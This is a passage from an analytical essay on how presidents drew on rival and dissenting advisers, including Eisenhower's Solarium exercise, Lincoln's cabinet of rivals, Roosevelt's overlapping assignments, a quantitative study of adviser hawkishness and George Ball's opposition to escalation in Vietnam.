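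Kennan claimed in his memoirs that the president had approved the concept proposed by his team, Task Force A, and he enjoyed having saddled Dulles, who had dismissed him from the State Department, with his policy. He may have overstated his success. If Hudson is right that the New Look aimed to contain communism, not roll it back, the government kept Task Force A's caution about war but dropped much of the offensive it proposed. The government also dropped the team's optimism about what the country could afford.

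The emphasis on keeping costs down looks like Eisenhower's own contribution. In an April 1953 speech, before the project began, he argued that every warship and rocket took something from people who were hungry or cold.

### Did the exercise form Eisenhower's view?

Solarium's documents stayed secret until the mid-1980s, and Eisenhower did not mention the project in his memoirs. Hudson writes that academics and journalists of the 1950s and 1960s commonly saw him as a passive president who left foreign policy to Dulles. After archivists opened a large collection of his papers in 1977, historians such as Fred Greenstein and Richard Immerman found a much more active president, who often dominated Dulles. Solarium came to look like a masterpiece of planning, which further improved Eisenhower's reputation. The later praise therefore reflects changing views of Eisenhower as well as new evidence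 about 1953.

Many scholars think Solarium strongly influenced Eisenhower's strategy. He wanted plenty of time for questions, and he asked the teams to draft a combined policy, which suggests he did not already have a finished one. DeMarco also reports that he was interested in particular arguments from all three teams.

Other evidence suggests that Eisenhower had largely made up his mind and used the exercise to bring his officials into line. Robert Bowie, who directed policy planning at the State Department, recalled that the president wanted officials to hear him say how things were going to be. Colonel Andrew Goodpaster, a member of Task Force C who later became Eisenhower's staff secretary, thought one aim was to deepen the understanding of the principal advisers, some of whom had little experience in the field. He added that once the administration had a single controlling idea, Eisenhower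 no longer needed to influence every decision. Kennan thought the exercise was most useful for telling Washington's officials what the new administration's outlook was. These recollections carry some weight because all three men took part, but they date from years later, when the men knew how the policy had turned out.

To decide between the two readings, historians would need a dated record of Eisenhower's views before 8 May on matters such as German reunification and nuclear retaliation, which they could compare with NSC 162/2. If he changed his position on a point that one of the teams had pressed, the exercise probably influenced him. If the main choices in the document already appear in his earlier letters and conversations, he probably used the exercise to persuade others. Evidence of whether his officials changed their positions over the summer would show whether he succeeded. Nobody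 has found a full record of the discussion on 16 July, and Cutler's memorandum gives the president's conclusions but not the questions he asked.

The April speech shows that Eisenhower was already worried about the cost of armaments, and his remarks about occupying Russia sound like the settled opinion of a general who had helped to occupy Germany. Neither view amounts to a strategy, but he probably knew what he would refuse, and used the teams both to work out the rest and to get his officials to accept it.

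### Who held real authority?

Eisenhower set the options, with Dulles's help, before any of the advocates began work, so no team could keep a rival strategy off the list, and he was not ratifying his advisers' choice. His control was weaker after 16 July, when he left Cutler to organise the next stage. The Planning Board was then interpreting what the president wanted, and whoever combines several proposals into one also has power over the agenda.

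Eisenhower could check much of what the teams told him because he had commanded the Allied forces in western Europe during the Second World War and later NATO's forces. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, his E was high before the teams presented. His knowledge mattered most on cost, where the rival teams agreed with one another but he disagreed with them. A less experienced president might have taken their agreement as proof that the country could afford the spending.

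Real disagreement between the teams lasted beyond the presentation, though Eisenhower deserves only part of the credit. He had arranged the contest, but he also asked the teams to merge their cases, and their differences stayed visible because they refused.

Eisenhower also seems to have gone against Dulles, his strongest foreign-policy adviser. The Bush Library quotes Dulles calling the existing course "fatal" because it was merely defensive, yet the administration kept containment as the basis of its policy. Dulles may have changed his mind by October, in which case Eisenhower did not have to overrule him.

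Rejecting all three strategies would have done little harm. No crisis forced a decision that week, and the government already had a statement of basic policy, NSC 153/1, to work from in the meantime. Eisenhower adopted none of the three as presented.

Eisenhower kept control while hearing competing advice in Solarium, but the case is poor evidence that the competition gave him that control. He had chosen the question, knew the field and could wait before deciding. A president without those advantages could hear the same six hours of argument and still depend on his staff to tell him which team was right.

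### Proposals to repeat it

Eisenhower's administration never made the method a regular procedure. A panel of experts produced the Gaither Report on national security in 1957, but Hudson finds its resemblance to Solarium only superficial. Eisenhower took little part in it, and when its findings leaked he came to doubt its usefulness. In November 1960, two months before Kennedy took office, Walt Rostow proposed at least 15 "action teams" for urgent problems, apparently without Solarium in mind. There is no record that Kennedy's administration tried them.

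Congress revived the name with the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, created through the defence authorisation act for 2019. The commission compared deterrence, persistent engagement with adversaries, and international norms. James Andrew Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argued that the original project had worked better partly because it served one person, a president who knew the subject very well, while the commission had to serve Congress.

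Smith and colleagues want to adapt the method for Britain, as part of a regular cycle of national strategy-making. They suggest trying it on one or two policy questions first, then using it on problems such as public health or migration driven by climate change. They say the method needs strategies that people in government or outside experts really believe in, and a separate panel to define them precisely. Each team needs a leader who believes in its case, and access to government information and expertise. The decision-maker then hears all the cases together and issues a written policy that makes clear what he has chosen and rejected. Another advantage, they add, is that an official assigned to argue an unpopular case can do so without seeming disloyal.

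Smith and colleagues leave open whether the method would work in social policy, where a government controls fewer of the factors that affect the outcome, and whether Parliament, the Cabinet or the prime minister should sponsor it. Secrecy protected the 1953 exercise from lobbying and let officials speak freely, but a domestic version might need public involvement to be legitimate. Wider membership could add experience but could also make the teams too large to work quickly.

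They put less weight on the leader's knowledge. They report Lewis's point about Eisenhower's expertise in an appendix but leave it out of their questions for a modern version. They estimate that Eisenhower spent about a day on the project at the start and another at the end, with occasional checks in between. That may have been enough for him, but a prime minister facing an unfamiliar subject would need more preparation, or independent help to test the teams' claims.

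They also describe Solarium as taking just over six weeks from inception to presidential decision, but that covers only the teams' work up to the presentation. The policy was not ready until the end of October. A government copying the method would have to allow for those extra months, and its leader would need to stay involved while staff turned the arguments into a policy.

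## Rivals in the cabinet: Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt

Abraham Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt relied on competition for power among their advisers to produce disagreement, whereas Eisenhower told his Solarium teams what to argue. Lincoln's first cabinet, formed in 1861, included men who had run against him for the Republican nomination. Roosevelt, president from 1933 to 1945, gave rival subordinates overlapping jobs so that each would have a reason to bring him information that another withheld.

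George wanted advisers with different views on policy, but rivals for the same office may agree about policy and still undermine one another. An ambitious adviser has a motive to expose a competitor's mistakes, which helps the leader, but also a motive to act behind the leader's back.

### The men Lincoln appointed

Four of Lincoln's competitors for the nomination joined his cabinet: William Seward as secretary of state, Salmon Chase at the Treasury, Simon Cameron at the War Department and Edward Bates as attorney general. *The Use and Abuse of Popular History* (Civil War Memory, 2008) quotes the historian James Oakes, who sees nothing new in this because presidents-elect traditionally reserved a cabinet post for their leading rival in the party, a practice John Quincy Adams began with Henry Clay. Oakes adds that rivals for a nomination are not political enemies, and that Lincoln could not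 conceivably have offered a post to his Democratic opponent. The range of opinion in the cabinet therefore had limits, and Lincoln was following party custom as much as looking for good advice.

### Seward's memorandum of 1 April 1861

When Lincoln took office in March 1861, the federal garrison at Fort Sumter, in Charleston harbour, had food until about mid-April. According to Emerging Civil War's *Misgovernance or Treason?* (2024), General Winfield Scott, senior officers and most of the cabinet thought a relief expedition was not feasible. Seward wanted to give up Sumter and reinforce Fort Pickens in Florida. Montgomery Blair, the postmaster general, offered to resign over giving up the fort, and his brother-in-law Gustavus Fox, a former naval officer, had a plan to resupply it. Lincoln chose Fox's plan against the majority. The disagreement gave him an option that his military advisers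 had ruled out and an expert to argue for it, though Blair had not competed with him for the nomination.

On 1 April Seward gave Lincoln a paper, "Some thoughts for the President's consideration", which *The Seward--Lincoln Memoranda* reprints. Seward complained that the administration had no policy after a month in office. He proposed to evacuate Sumter, defend the other southern forts, and demand explanations from Spain and France, going to war if their answers were unsatisfactory. He wrote that either the president or a cabinet member he chose had to direct the policy constantly, and that all debate had to end once the administration adopted it.

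In *Abraham Lincoln to William Seward, April 1, 1861*, Lincoln replied that he had announced a policy of holding the government's property in his inaugural address, with Seward's approval. Seward's domestic programme, he wrote, differed from that policy only in abandoning Sumter. Lincoln refused to hand over control, writing that if one person had to direct the policy, "I must do it", but he still expected the advice of the whole cabinet on points that came up later.

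Schauffler, in an essay for Dickinson College, writes that Lincoln read the reply aloud to Seward. Lincoln did not humiliate Seward in public. Civil War Meanderings (2011) quotes Lincoln's secretaries, John Nicolay and John Hay, who knew of no other cabinet member learning of the exchange. Lincoln had seen the danger early. According to a historian quoted by Dickinson College, he told Nicolay in early March that he could not let Seward "take the first trick".

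Tulane University's *Final Orders* gives a more favourable account of Seward. Many northerners shared Seward's view that Lincoln had no policy, and the historian Allan Nevins argued that Seward hoped southerners might join a war against Spain rather than see Cuba drawn towards the free-soil North. Seward's advice may have deserved a hearing even though his bid for control did not.

On the same day that Lincoln refused Seward control in his written reply, he gave him much of it in practice. Seward brought two officers to the White House, Captain Montgomery Meigs and Lieutenant David Porter, with a secret plan to reinforce Fort Pickens. Lincoln left the details to Seward and signed a bundle of orders, many without reading them. One gave Porter the warship *Powhatan*. Others reassigned senior naval officers without the knowledge of Gideon Welles, the navy secretary.

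Welles came at about six that evening to ask for an explanation, and Lincoln told him to disregard the reassignments. But Lincoln did not tell him about the ship, which Welles was preparing for the Sumter expedition. By 5 April, according to Tulane University, officials at the New York navy yard could see that two expeditions had claims to it. Welles recalled that he and Seward went to Lincoln near midnight on 6 April, and that Lincoln told Seward to return the ship. Porter had an order signed by the president, so he refused to give up the ship on a telegram signed by Seward and took it to Florida.

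Rivalry threatened Lincoln in this episode, but it also helped him find out what he had signed. Welles was protective of his department, so he examined the orders and told Lincoln what was in them. This worked only for the papers Welles saw. Seward's advice on Sumter was also hard for Lincoln to weigh because, by Welles's account, Seward had reached a private understanding with leading secessionists that nobody would reinforce the fort. Welles wrote this account years later and plainly resented Seward's interference, so his view of Seward's motives calls for some caution.

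### Emancipation, July 1862

On 13 July 1862, during a carriage ride, Lincoln told Seward and Welles that he had almost decided to free the slaves by proclamation if the rebels kept fighting. Both men were inclined to agree, though Seward wanted time to think. On 22 July Lincoln read a draft to the cabinet. He later told the painter Francis Carpenter that he had opened the meeting by saying he had made up his mind and was not asking whether to act.

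The members still raised objections. Blair feared that the proclamation would lose the autumn elections, a risk Lincoln had already considered. Seward supported the measure but objected to its timing. He argued that after that summer's defeats people would take it for a desperate government's cry for help, so Lincoln should wait for a military success. Lincoln told Carpenter that he had overlooked this point entirely. He put the draft away and issued a preliminary proclamation on 22 September, five days after Antietam.

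Lincoln supplied the option himself, kept it despite Blair's objection, and changed the date because of an argument he could judge. This is the clearest of the three episodes in which advice informed his choice but left it with him. Rivalry probably contributed little. A competent secretary of state with no ambition to be president could have made Seward's point, and Seward did not have to expose anything a colleague was hiding. The cabinet also did not check Lincoln on the main question, because he had already decided it.

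### The crisis of December 1862

In December 1862, soon after the Union defeat at Fredericksburg, a group of Republican senators pressed Lincoln to dismiss Seward, who they thought had too much influence over him. They had some reason to complain about how the cabinet worked. Welles recalled that in the first weeks Seward had called its meetings, sometimes leaving members out. Lincoln had nobody like George's custodian, and for a time Seward, himself one of the competing advisers, helped decide who attended. When Chase asked on the others' behalf for regular meetings, Seward objected, but Lincoln sided with the majority. Even after the cabinet began to meet twice a week, Chase and others often learned of government business from the newspapers.

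Seward offered his resignation. On the evening of 19 December, Lincoln had the senators meet with the rest of the cabinet. Chase, whom Welles suspected of feeding the senators' discontent, had to speak in front of his colleagues, and he largely supported Lincoln's account of how the cabinet worked. Lincoln then asked the senators whether they still wanted Seward out. Several did, and others declined to answer.

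The next morning Chase brought a letter of resignation but seemed reluctant to hand it over. Lincoln, delighted, took it from him and told Welles that it "cuts the Gordian knot". With resignations from both Seward and Chase, Lincoln could refuse both without giving either faction a victory. The two men were back at work within days.

Pinsker, in *The Myth of 'Rivals'*, quotes Lincoln telling a friend that "we are now on the brink of destruction". The rivalry between Seward and Chase had given senators an opening to dictate who advised the president, and it did not bring him a better choice on any policy. It did give him a way out of the crisis, because each man's departure would have upset a different part of the party. Welles had quarreled with Seward but advised Lincoln to keep him, because he thought the Senate had no right to choose the cabinet. A rival can evidently set aside his grievances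 when giving advice, but Lincoln could not count on it.

### Goodwin's thesis and the replies

Doris Kearns Goodwin made Lincoln's cabinet famous in *Team of Rivals* (2005). According to Pinsker's summary, she argues that Lincoln showed political genius in managing his former competitors, and that his quiet confidence and emotional intelligence let him turn them into an effective team. Barack Obama admired the book and described Lincoln's cabinet as a way of putting personal feelings aside in a crisis.

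Pinsker thinks the arrangement worked badly. Of the four competitors, only Seward stayed through Lincoln's first term. Cameron was removed and then censured by the House for a corrupt and inept record at the War Department, Chase never stopped trying to replace Lincoln, and Bates was disgusted by his colleagues' manoeuvring. Pinsker also blames disloyalty and infighting in the cabinet for part of the Union's early failure in the war, and notes that Lincoln offended old friends by passing them over. Oakes makes the narrower objection that if presidents had long appointed party rivals, Lincoln's appointments are weak evidence of unusual genius.

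The departures show that the arrangement had drawbacks, but they don't show that the advice was bad. Chase stayed for more than three years, and an adviser may be useful until he becomes intolerable. Nobody can compare the record with that of a cabinet of Lincoln's friends, who might have quarrelled less but overlooked more problems.

Pinsker's best evidence on control comes from Hay's diary. Hay thought that by the summer of 1863 Lincoln ruled the cabinet with "tyrannous authority" and decided the most important matters without argument. Goodwin therefore has good reason to admire Lincoln's mastery of the men around him. But a president can master his advisers without using their disagreements to decide, and Hay's remark suggests that by then Lincoln relied more on his own judgement.

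### Roosevelt's overlapping jobs

Roosevelt made competition part of his daily method. In *Presidential Power* (1960), Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had worked in the White House, recounted what one of Roosevelt's aides told him. The aide would spend days digging out a story and then find that the president already knew it, along with something the aide had missed. Roosevelt usually didn't say where he had heard it. After this happened once or twice, the aide became much more careful with his information.

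Roosevelt's work-relief programme of 1935 shows how he could use one adviser to check another. Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, ran the Public Works Administration and chaired the committee that recommended how to allot nearly $5 billion. Harry Hopkins ran the new Works Progress Administration. Roosevelt's executive order creating that agency also made Hopkins responsible for reporting to the president on the progress of the whole programme and recommending remedies for avoidable delays. Ickes spent carefully and slowly, while Hopkins wanted to put people to work at once. Hopkins therefore had every reason to report delays in Ickes's projects, and Roosevelt could expect to hear about them.

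Hopkins's agency wanted the same money, however, so he was not a neutral inspector. He could report delays that Ickes might play down, but he could also exaggerate the drawbacks of large, lasting works that took time to plan. Roosevelt had to know enough to discount both men's claims and had to spend time on their quarrels.

In *Managing the White House* (1974), a comparison of presidents' management styles, Richard Tanner Johnson called Roosevelt's system competitive. His other two types were collegial and formalistic. In a collegial system, such as Kennedy's, advisers work on a problem as a team with the president at the centre. In a formalistic system, such as Eisenhower's or Nixon's, staff and departments send analysis up through fixed channels. Johnson listed benefits and drawbacks for all three.

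| | Main benefits | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | Puts the president in touch with many sources; produces new and workable ideas | Takes much of his time; exposes him to partial or biased information; may favour what is workable over what is best; encourages aides to pursue their own interests; wears them out |
| Collegial | Combines good analysis with political realism; less conflict among staff | Takes much of his time; requires unusual skill in managing people; the team may close itself to outsiders |
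| Formalistic | Orderly and thorough analysis; saves the president's time | Screening may distort information and hide public feeling; slow or clumsy in a crisis |

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Roosevelt's method was a way of raising E, his own chance of learning what he needed to know. But it used up his time, which an overloaded leader lacks. A formalistic system saves that time but gives agenda power to the people who screen the papers.

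### What happens when the mix of advisers changes

Lincoln and Roosevelt are only two presidents, and both were unusually skilled politicians. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) studied more generally whether advisers' leanings affect what presidents decide. They collected records of 2,685 meetings between presidents and their foreign-policy advisers from 1947 to 1988, under eight presidents from Truman to Reagan. About 29 per cent were formal National Security Council meetings. The records contain 104,504 separate contributions by 1,134 people.

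The researchers wanted to measure each person's hawkishness, meaning his general readiness to use or threaten force, without inferring it from what he said in the meetings. They used Cold War surveys in which foreign-policy leaders had answered 15 questions on topics such as containing communism by force. They fitted a statistical model to estimate how the answers varied with party, education, military service, diplomatic experience and other features of a person's background, then applied it to the biographies of the presidents and advisers. Because the score is predicted from background, it won't reflect the views of a general who had come to hate war.

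In a sample of 258 meetings, about a third of presidents' contributions to the discussion sought information or opinions, and 64 per cent of the meetings included some debate. In another sample, people at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than those at the 20th.

In the main analysis, the researchers classed 702 of 950 decisions about adversaries as conflictual, ranging from threats to the use of force, and the other 248 as cooperative. They averaged the advisers' hawkishness in each meeting, giving more weight to those who spoke more often. With other factors held constant, the expected number of conflictual decisions per meeting rose from 0.14 with the least hawkish mix of advisers to 0.42 with the most hawkish. The president's own hawkishness made almost no difference (0.26 against 0.28), although eight presidents are too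 few to settle that point.

A threefold increase is the difference between the extremes. With the model's coefficient of 2.983, a rise of 0.1 in the advisers' average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, goes with about 35 per cent more conflictual decisions, with a margin of error from roughly 12 to 62 per cent. For example, Admiral Radford, who had proposed the air strikes at Dien Bien Phu, scores 0.72 in the study, and Vice President Nixon scores 0.42. If only these two advisers spoke and Radford's share of the discussion rose from half to three-quarters, the model would predict about a quarter more conflictual decisions, even though the advisers were the same.

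Presidents might cause this pattern themselves by inviting hawks when they already intend to be tough. Jost and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing meetings within the same administration and controlling for the topics on the agenda. They also ran a monthly analysis based on the senior NSC members in office rather than on meetings, and found that the United States entered more militarised disputes when those members were more hawkish. Only about 4 to 18 per cent of the variation in hawkishness lay between administrations, so presidents were not simply hiring people like themselves. These checks make it more likely that advisers influenced decisions, but a president can still appoint a hawk because he expects trouble.

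If advisers do influence a president's decisions, replacing a dove with a hawk may change his policy even if his own views had not changed beforehand. Lincoln chose his cabinet largely to hold his party together, and a president who does that is also choosing which arguments he will hear. Whoever controls attendance and speaking time then has some authority over the result, as Seward did while he was summoning Lincoln's cabinet.

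The study does not show that presidents merely ratified their advisers' views. A president who accepts a good argument for force has made a decision, and Jost and colleagues do not separate presidents who changed their minds from those who had no settled view until their advisers gave them one. They also leave out meetings the president did not attend, where advisers may already have narrowed the options.

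Hawkish advisers had no less effect under experienced presidents than under inexperienced ones, which counts against the idea that knowledge protects a leader. Eisenhower, whose expertise was so important in Solarium, accounts for 417 of the 950 decisions. Years of experience are a crude measure of what a president knows about a particular question, but the result suggests that even a knowledgeable president should care who the advisers are.

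Presidents can respond by managing the mix of advisers. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Advisors*, write that leaders design their decision-making processes partly to regulate advisers' influence. Formal results on opposed advisers show that the benefit of having them depends on how their aims relate to the leader's, so the obvious approach of appointing equal numbers of hawks and doves may not be enough. Two advisers can disagree about using force and still both want a larger budget or want to keep a failure quiet, and a president who balanced them only on hawkishness would hear nothing about either from their debate.

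## Official dissenters who were heard and overruled

A president can appoint advisers who disagree, listen to all of them, and do what he would have done anyway. In July 1965 Lyndon Johnson heard George Ball, the under secretary of state, argue against going to war in Vietnam, and a week later he announced he was sending large numbers of troops. In September 2023 an Israeli officer whose job was to dispute the army's assessments reportedly warned that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, and the army went on believing that Hamas was deterred.

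### George Ball's memoranda

Ball had often worked in Paris as a lawyer after the Second World War, and he knew how France had lost its war in Vietnam. In November 1961 he warned President Kennedy that sending combat troops would lead to 300,000 men in the paddies and jungles within five years. Kennedy told him he was crazy. According to *George Ball’s Dissent in the 1960s* (White, 2007), Ball attended 25 meetings on Vietnam with Kennedy and never again spoke out in that way. He also helped draft the Tonkin Gulf Resolution of August 1964, which gave Johnson the authority to use force.

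Johnson encouraged Ball to dissent. On 19 September 1964 Ball opposed a proposal by Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, to send a naval patrol into the Gulf of Tonkin. Johnson saw merit on both sides and wanted help judging the more hawkish advisers' case, so he asked Ball, who sincerely opposed it, to act as its critic.

By 5 October Ball had written a 67-page memorandum with four options: continue as before, take over the war with American troops, bomb North Vietnam, or negotiate. He argued that bombing would not make the government in Saigon more stable. It would lead North Vietnam to send troops south, and Johnson would then have to send American troops to meet them. Ball preferred a settlement, even one that brought the Viet Cong, the South Vietnamese communists, into a coalition government.

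Ball gave copies of his paper to McNamara, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, but not to Johnson, whom he did not want to distract during the election campaign. The four men discussed it on 7 November, and the other three rejected it. Ball recalled that McNamara treated the paper "like a poisonous snake". Johnson saw it only in late February 1965, after Ball had passed it to Bill Moyers, a presidential aide. By then Johnson had approved a sustained bombing campaign, which Ball had not opposed in the meetings that led to it. Johnson found the paper fascinating and wanted to know why he had not read it before.

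According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, in the State Department's published records, William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and a senior State Department official, remembered Johnson asking for the paper at a meeting on 3 October, though neither the president's diary nor Rusk's appointment book lists such a meeting. If Bundy remembered correctly, Johnson asked for a case against the war and then did not read it for more than four months.

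Ball wrote three more memoranda between 18 June and 1 July 1965. In the first he was willing to accept more troops for a trial period, but in the other two he urged Johnson to start getting out. In the last, *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam*, Ball (1965) argued that as long as Americans only advised and assisted, the war remained a civil war between Asians and the United States could leave with limited damage. Once American troops had suffered large casualties, the United States could not stop short of complete success without national humiliation, and Ball thought humiliation was more likely than success.

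According to the Defense Department's secret history of the war, published on Famous Trials as *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*, Ball alone was willing to accept a certain but limited humiliation to avoid the risk of a military defeat later. John McNaughton, one of McNamara's senior officials, gave 70 per cent of the weight among American aims to avoiding a humiliating defeat, 20 per cent to keeping territory out of Chinese hands and 10 per cent to a better life for the South Vietnamese. Ball's argument had force even with those weights, because losing after years of fighting would humiliate the country more than leaving early. They disagreed largely about how likely the United States was to lose, which Johnson could not easily check for himself.

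### The meetings of July 1965

McNamara (1965) wrote the main list of options, in *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*. The United States could withdraw on the best terms available, hold at about 75,000 troops while its position probably weakened, or expand substantially. In his memorandum of 20 July, McNamara (1965) warned that the terms of a withdrawal would almost certainly humiliate the United States. He recommended expansion. Vassar College's *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara’s Memo to President Johnson* gives the numbers as about 175,000 troops in 1965 and perhaps 100,000 more early in 1966.

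Johnson's advisers met the next morning and began planning the announcement before he arrived. According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting*, McNamara wanted a public statement within a week, and McGeorge Bundy suggested that Rusk follow the president's speech with a statement of "total unanimity". Ball objected that preparing the country for the decision was different from facing what the decision meant.

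Johnson joined the meeting at 11:30 and asked why a decision was needed, what the alternatives were, and whether anyone opposed McNamara's plan. Ball foresaw "a perilous voyage" and doubted that the United States could win, but promised his support if Johnson went ahead. When Johnson asked for another course, Ball suggested negotiating and accepting a probable communist takeover. Johnson wanted to discuss this fully, but Ball replied that they had already done so and that he had had his "day in court". Johnson said Ball had pointed out the danger without proposing an alternative, and called the group back that afternoon to hear one.

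In the afternoon Ball predicted a long war with a messy end. He showed Johnson a chart of casualties and public support during the Korean War, and argued that rising casualties would create pressure to strike at the heart of North Vietnam. He proposed making demands that the South Vietnamese government could not accept, so that it would ask the Americans to leave. He admitted that the North would then control the South. Johnson asked whether other countries would call the United States a paper tiger for breaking the word of three presidents. Ball thought it would be worse if the mightiest power in the world could not defeat guerrillas.

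Johnson was clearly worried about one of Ball's points, whether Western troops could fight successfully in jungle and rice paddies without good intelligence. He told McNamara and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to think seriously about it. Both had argued for the plan that morning, so Johnson was asking its advocates to check the main objection to it. McGeorge Bundy said that his staff's function was to argue both sides, but he then sided with McNamara, as did Rusk and Henry Cabot Lodge, the returning ambassador to Saigon. The commanders and diplomats responsible for the war also agreed with McNamara. Ball had no comparable support in the room, and Alexander George wanted a custodian to correct this kind of imbalance.

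On 22 July Johnson met the military chiefs and then a group that included three outside advisers, one of them his friend Clark Clifford, a lawyer. Ball learned that Clifford shared his doubts and gave him the memoranda, which Clifford read late into the night. On 25 July, at Camp David, Clifford told Johnson that he could see nothing but catastrophe for the country.

In *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)*, an extract from his memoirs, Johnson describes the five courses he finally laid out: use the Strategic Air Command's bombers to force the enemy to submit, go home, stay at the present level and keep losing ground, put the country on a war footing, or give the commanders the men and supplies they said they needed. He chose the last, and each adviser agreed when asked in turn. He announced the decision on 28 July.

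### The domestication of dissenters

James Thomson, who thought Johnson's advisers had converged on bombing, worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House until 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) describes what he calls the "domestication of dissenters". The dissenter wants to stay in the group, and his colleagues want a clear conscience, so they make him welcome. Ball's colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and invited him to speak from time to time, but escalation continued. Thomson supposes that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, while the others felt they had given the case for restraint a full hearing. Moyers also had doubts, and Johnson is said to have greeted him affectionately as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

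Thomson connects this with the "effectiveness" trap. An official who objects too often loses influence, so he keeps quiet on one issue to have a say on the next. If he resigned, he would lose even that say, and an American official has no parliamentary back bench to return to. Ball's record fits this well. He said he kept silent about the first reprisal bombing in February 1965 because dissent was bound to fail, and he stayed in office until the autumn of 1966. The New York Review of Books notes that he left out of discouragement over the war, not in protest.

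Ball's persistence suggests that being heard did not satisfy him. He kept writing after every rebuff and looked for allies, including Clifford and the Soviet expert Llewellyn Thompson. White believes that Johnson disliked this recruiting and thought one devil's advocate was enough. Thomson allows that things might have become worse faster if Ball had kept silent.

A dissenter's reputation changes how much a leader can learn from the mere fact that he objects. Suppose a leader thinks a plan is as likely to fail as to succeed. One adviser objects to 60 per cent of plans that would fail and only 10 per cent of those that would succeed. If he objects, the leader should put the chance of failure at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 86 per cent. Another adviser has the job of objecting, so he opposes 95 per cent of the bad plans and 90 per cent of the good ones. His objection should raise the estimate only to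 51 per cent. (The figures are invented, but they show the size of the effect.)

Ball had objected rarely enough to be more like the first adviser, but by making him the official critic, Johnson gave everyone a reason to discount his objections as they would the second adviser's. This discounting applies only to the fact that an adviser objected, so a leader who can test the argument himself may still learn as much from a habitual critic as from anyone. Discounting therefore does the most damage to a leader who depends on his advisers' judgement because he lacks his own.

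### Did Johnson stage the debate or weigh it?

The strongest evidence that the July debate was for show is a memorandum McGeorge Bundy wrote on 1 July. According to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 July 1965*, Bundy suggested that Johnson would want to "listen hard" to Ball's recommendation "and then reject his proposal". On 21 July the advisers talked of a unanimous statement, which also suggests that the debate was for show. William Bundy recalled that Johnson met McNamara and Rusk privately between that day's two sessions, though no other record of the meeting has been found. Before Ball presented his alternative, Johnson said he felt that losing would be more dangerous than risking more troops. Two days after Kennedy's assassination, with Ball in the room, Johnson had vowed not to lose in Vietnam.

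Most of this shows what Johnson's aides expected him to do. Johnson himself sounded much less certain when he telephoned with McNamara on the morning of 2 July, and he had little reason to pretend in a private call with the man who had written the plan. He said the proposals depressed him, and asked whether the United States could be sure of winning even with all its bombers, or whether a few Viet Cong could keep the war going indefinitely. He also doubted that the country would support the war, and admitted that he had not intended to commit so many ground troops when he asked Congress for the Tonkin Gulf Resolution. McNamara told him that the advisers had deliberately left their differences unreconciled so that he could see the whole range of their views.

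Johnson also changed McNamara's plan. McNamara wanted to call up 235,000 reservists, but Johnson refused to call them up in large numbers because he did not want to alarm the Soviet Union and China or put the country on a war footing. Overruling his strongest adviser on a question with large military and political consequences is hard to reconcile with the idea that he merely ratified McNamara's proposals. Francis Bator, who served on Johnson's staff, writes in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices* that Johnson overruled cabinet officers and staff whenever he thought they were mistaken.

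In an interview from the LBJ Library (2025), McGeorge Bundy says that if Johnson had sided with Ball, the decision would have stuck, because he and McNamara were used to presidents deciding against their advice. Bundy had an interest in placing the responsibility for the war with Johnson, but no evidence suggests that the advisers would have resisted. Johnson's own fears were about voters and allies. He expected a debate over "who lost Vietnam" that would be even more destructive than the one that followed the communist victory in China.

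A leader who hears dissent and rejects it has still made a choice, and this was largely true of Johnson. He knew what Ball proposed, asked the right questions about the alternative and had the power to adopt it. Ball was not his only source for the case against the war, since Bundy (1965) set out similar objections that July, including that the United States was sending conventional troops to do an unconventional job. Johnson kept real authority over the decision, though the dissent seems to have had little influence on it.

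The defence is weaker as an account of how well Johnson was advised. He set aside Ball's central forecast without getting an independent judgement of it. In his memoirs he then justified the result by citing the long discussion of Ball's approach as evidence that he had weighed every argument. A president who had decided in advance could have held the same meeting and written the same passage, so outsiders need evidence like the 2 July call to tell whether the decision was still open.

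### Eisenhower and Indochina, 1954

Eleven years earlier, Eisenhower had faced a similar choice over Dien Bien Phu and stayed out. In *How Presidents Test Reality*, Burke and Greenstein use declassified records and interviews to compare how well each president used advice and information, without judging whether his decision was right. Both presidents had intense debates with aides for and against intervention, so the presence of dissent cannot explain why only one intervened.

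Belief in the stakes does not explain the difference either. At a press conference on 7 April 1954, Eisenhower answered a question about Indochina with the domino theory, the idea that one country's fall to communism would bring down its neighbours. The Indochina chapter of *Eisenhower for Our Time* (Cornell University Press) opens with his answer. Johnson relied on much the same idea in 1965.

The dissenters' standing differed more. General Ridgway, who opposed intervention, was head of the army and would have had to supply the troops if Admiral Radford's air strikes failed. Ball was a civilian diplomat who contradicted the defence secretary and the generals about whether soldiers could win. Eisenhower told the National Security Council on 1 April that the split among the Joint Chiefs troubled him, but then said intervention was a question for "statesmen", according to a passage in the blog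 Far Outliers' *Daily Archives* (2025). He took the disagreement seriously but did not let the military settle the matter. As a former general, he could also judge a military forecast himself, while Johnson had to choose whose forecast to believe.

Eisenhower may have run the better process, but he also faced an easier choice than Johnson. The Wilson Quarterly's *Misadventure Revisited* points out that American policy had long aimed both to prevent a communist takeover and to avoid a major war in Asia, and that these aims did not conflict acutely until 1965. Eisenhower could refuse to fight and still back a new government in the South after the French withdrew, while Johnson's Vietnamese ally was already losing.

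### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Ball at least got an answer from the president, but an official unit can keep producing dissent that nobody has to answer. After Egypt and Syria's surprise attack in October 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against its prevailing assessments. The unit is called Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". Its head can send papers to senior military and political decision-makers and speak at intelligence reviews, so he does not depend on the analysts he criticises to pass on his views.

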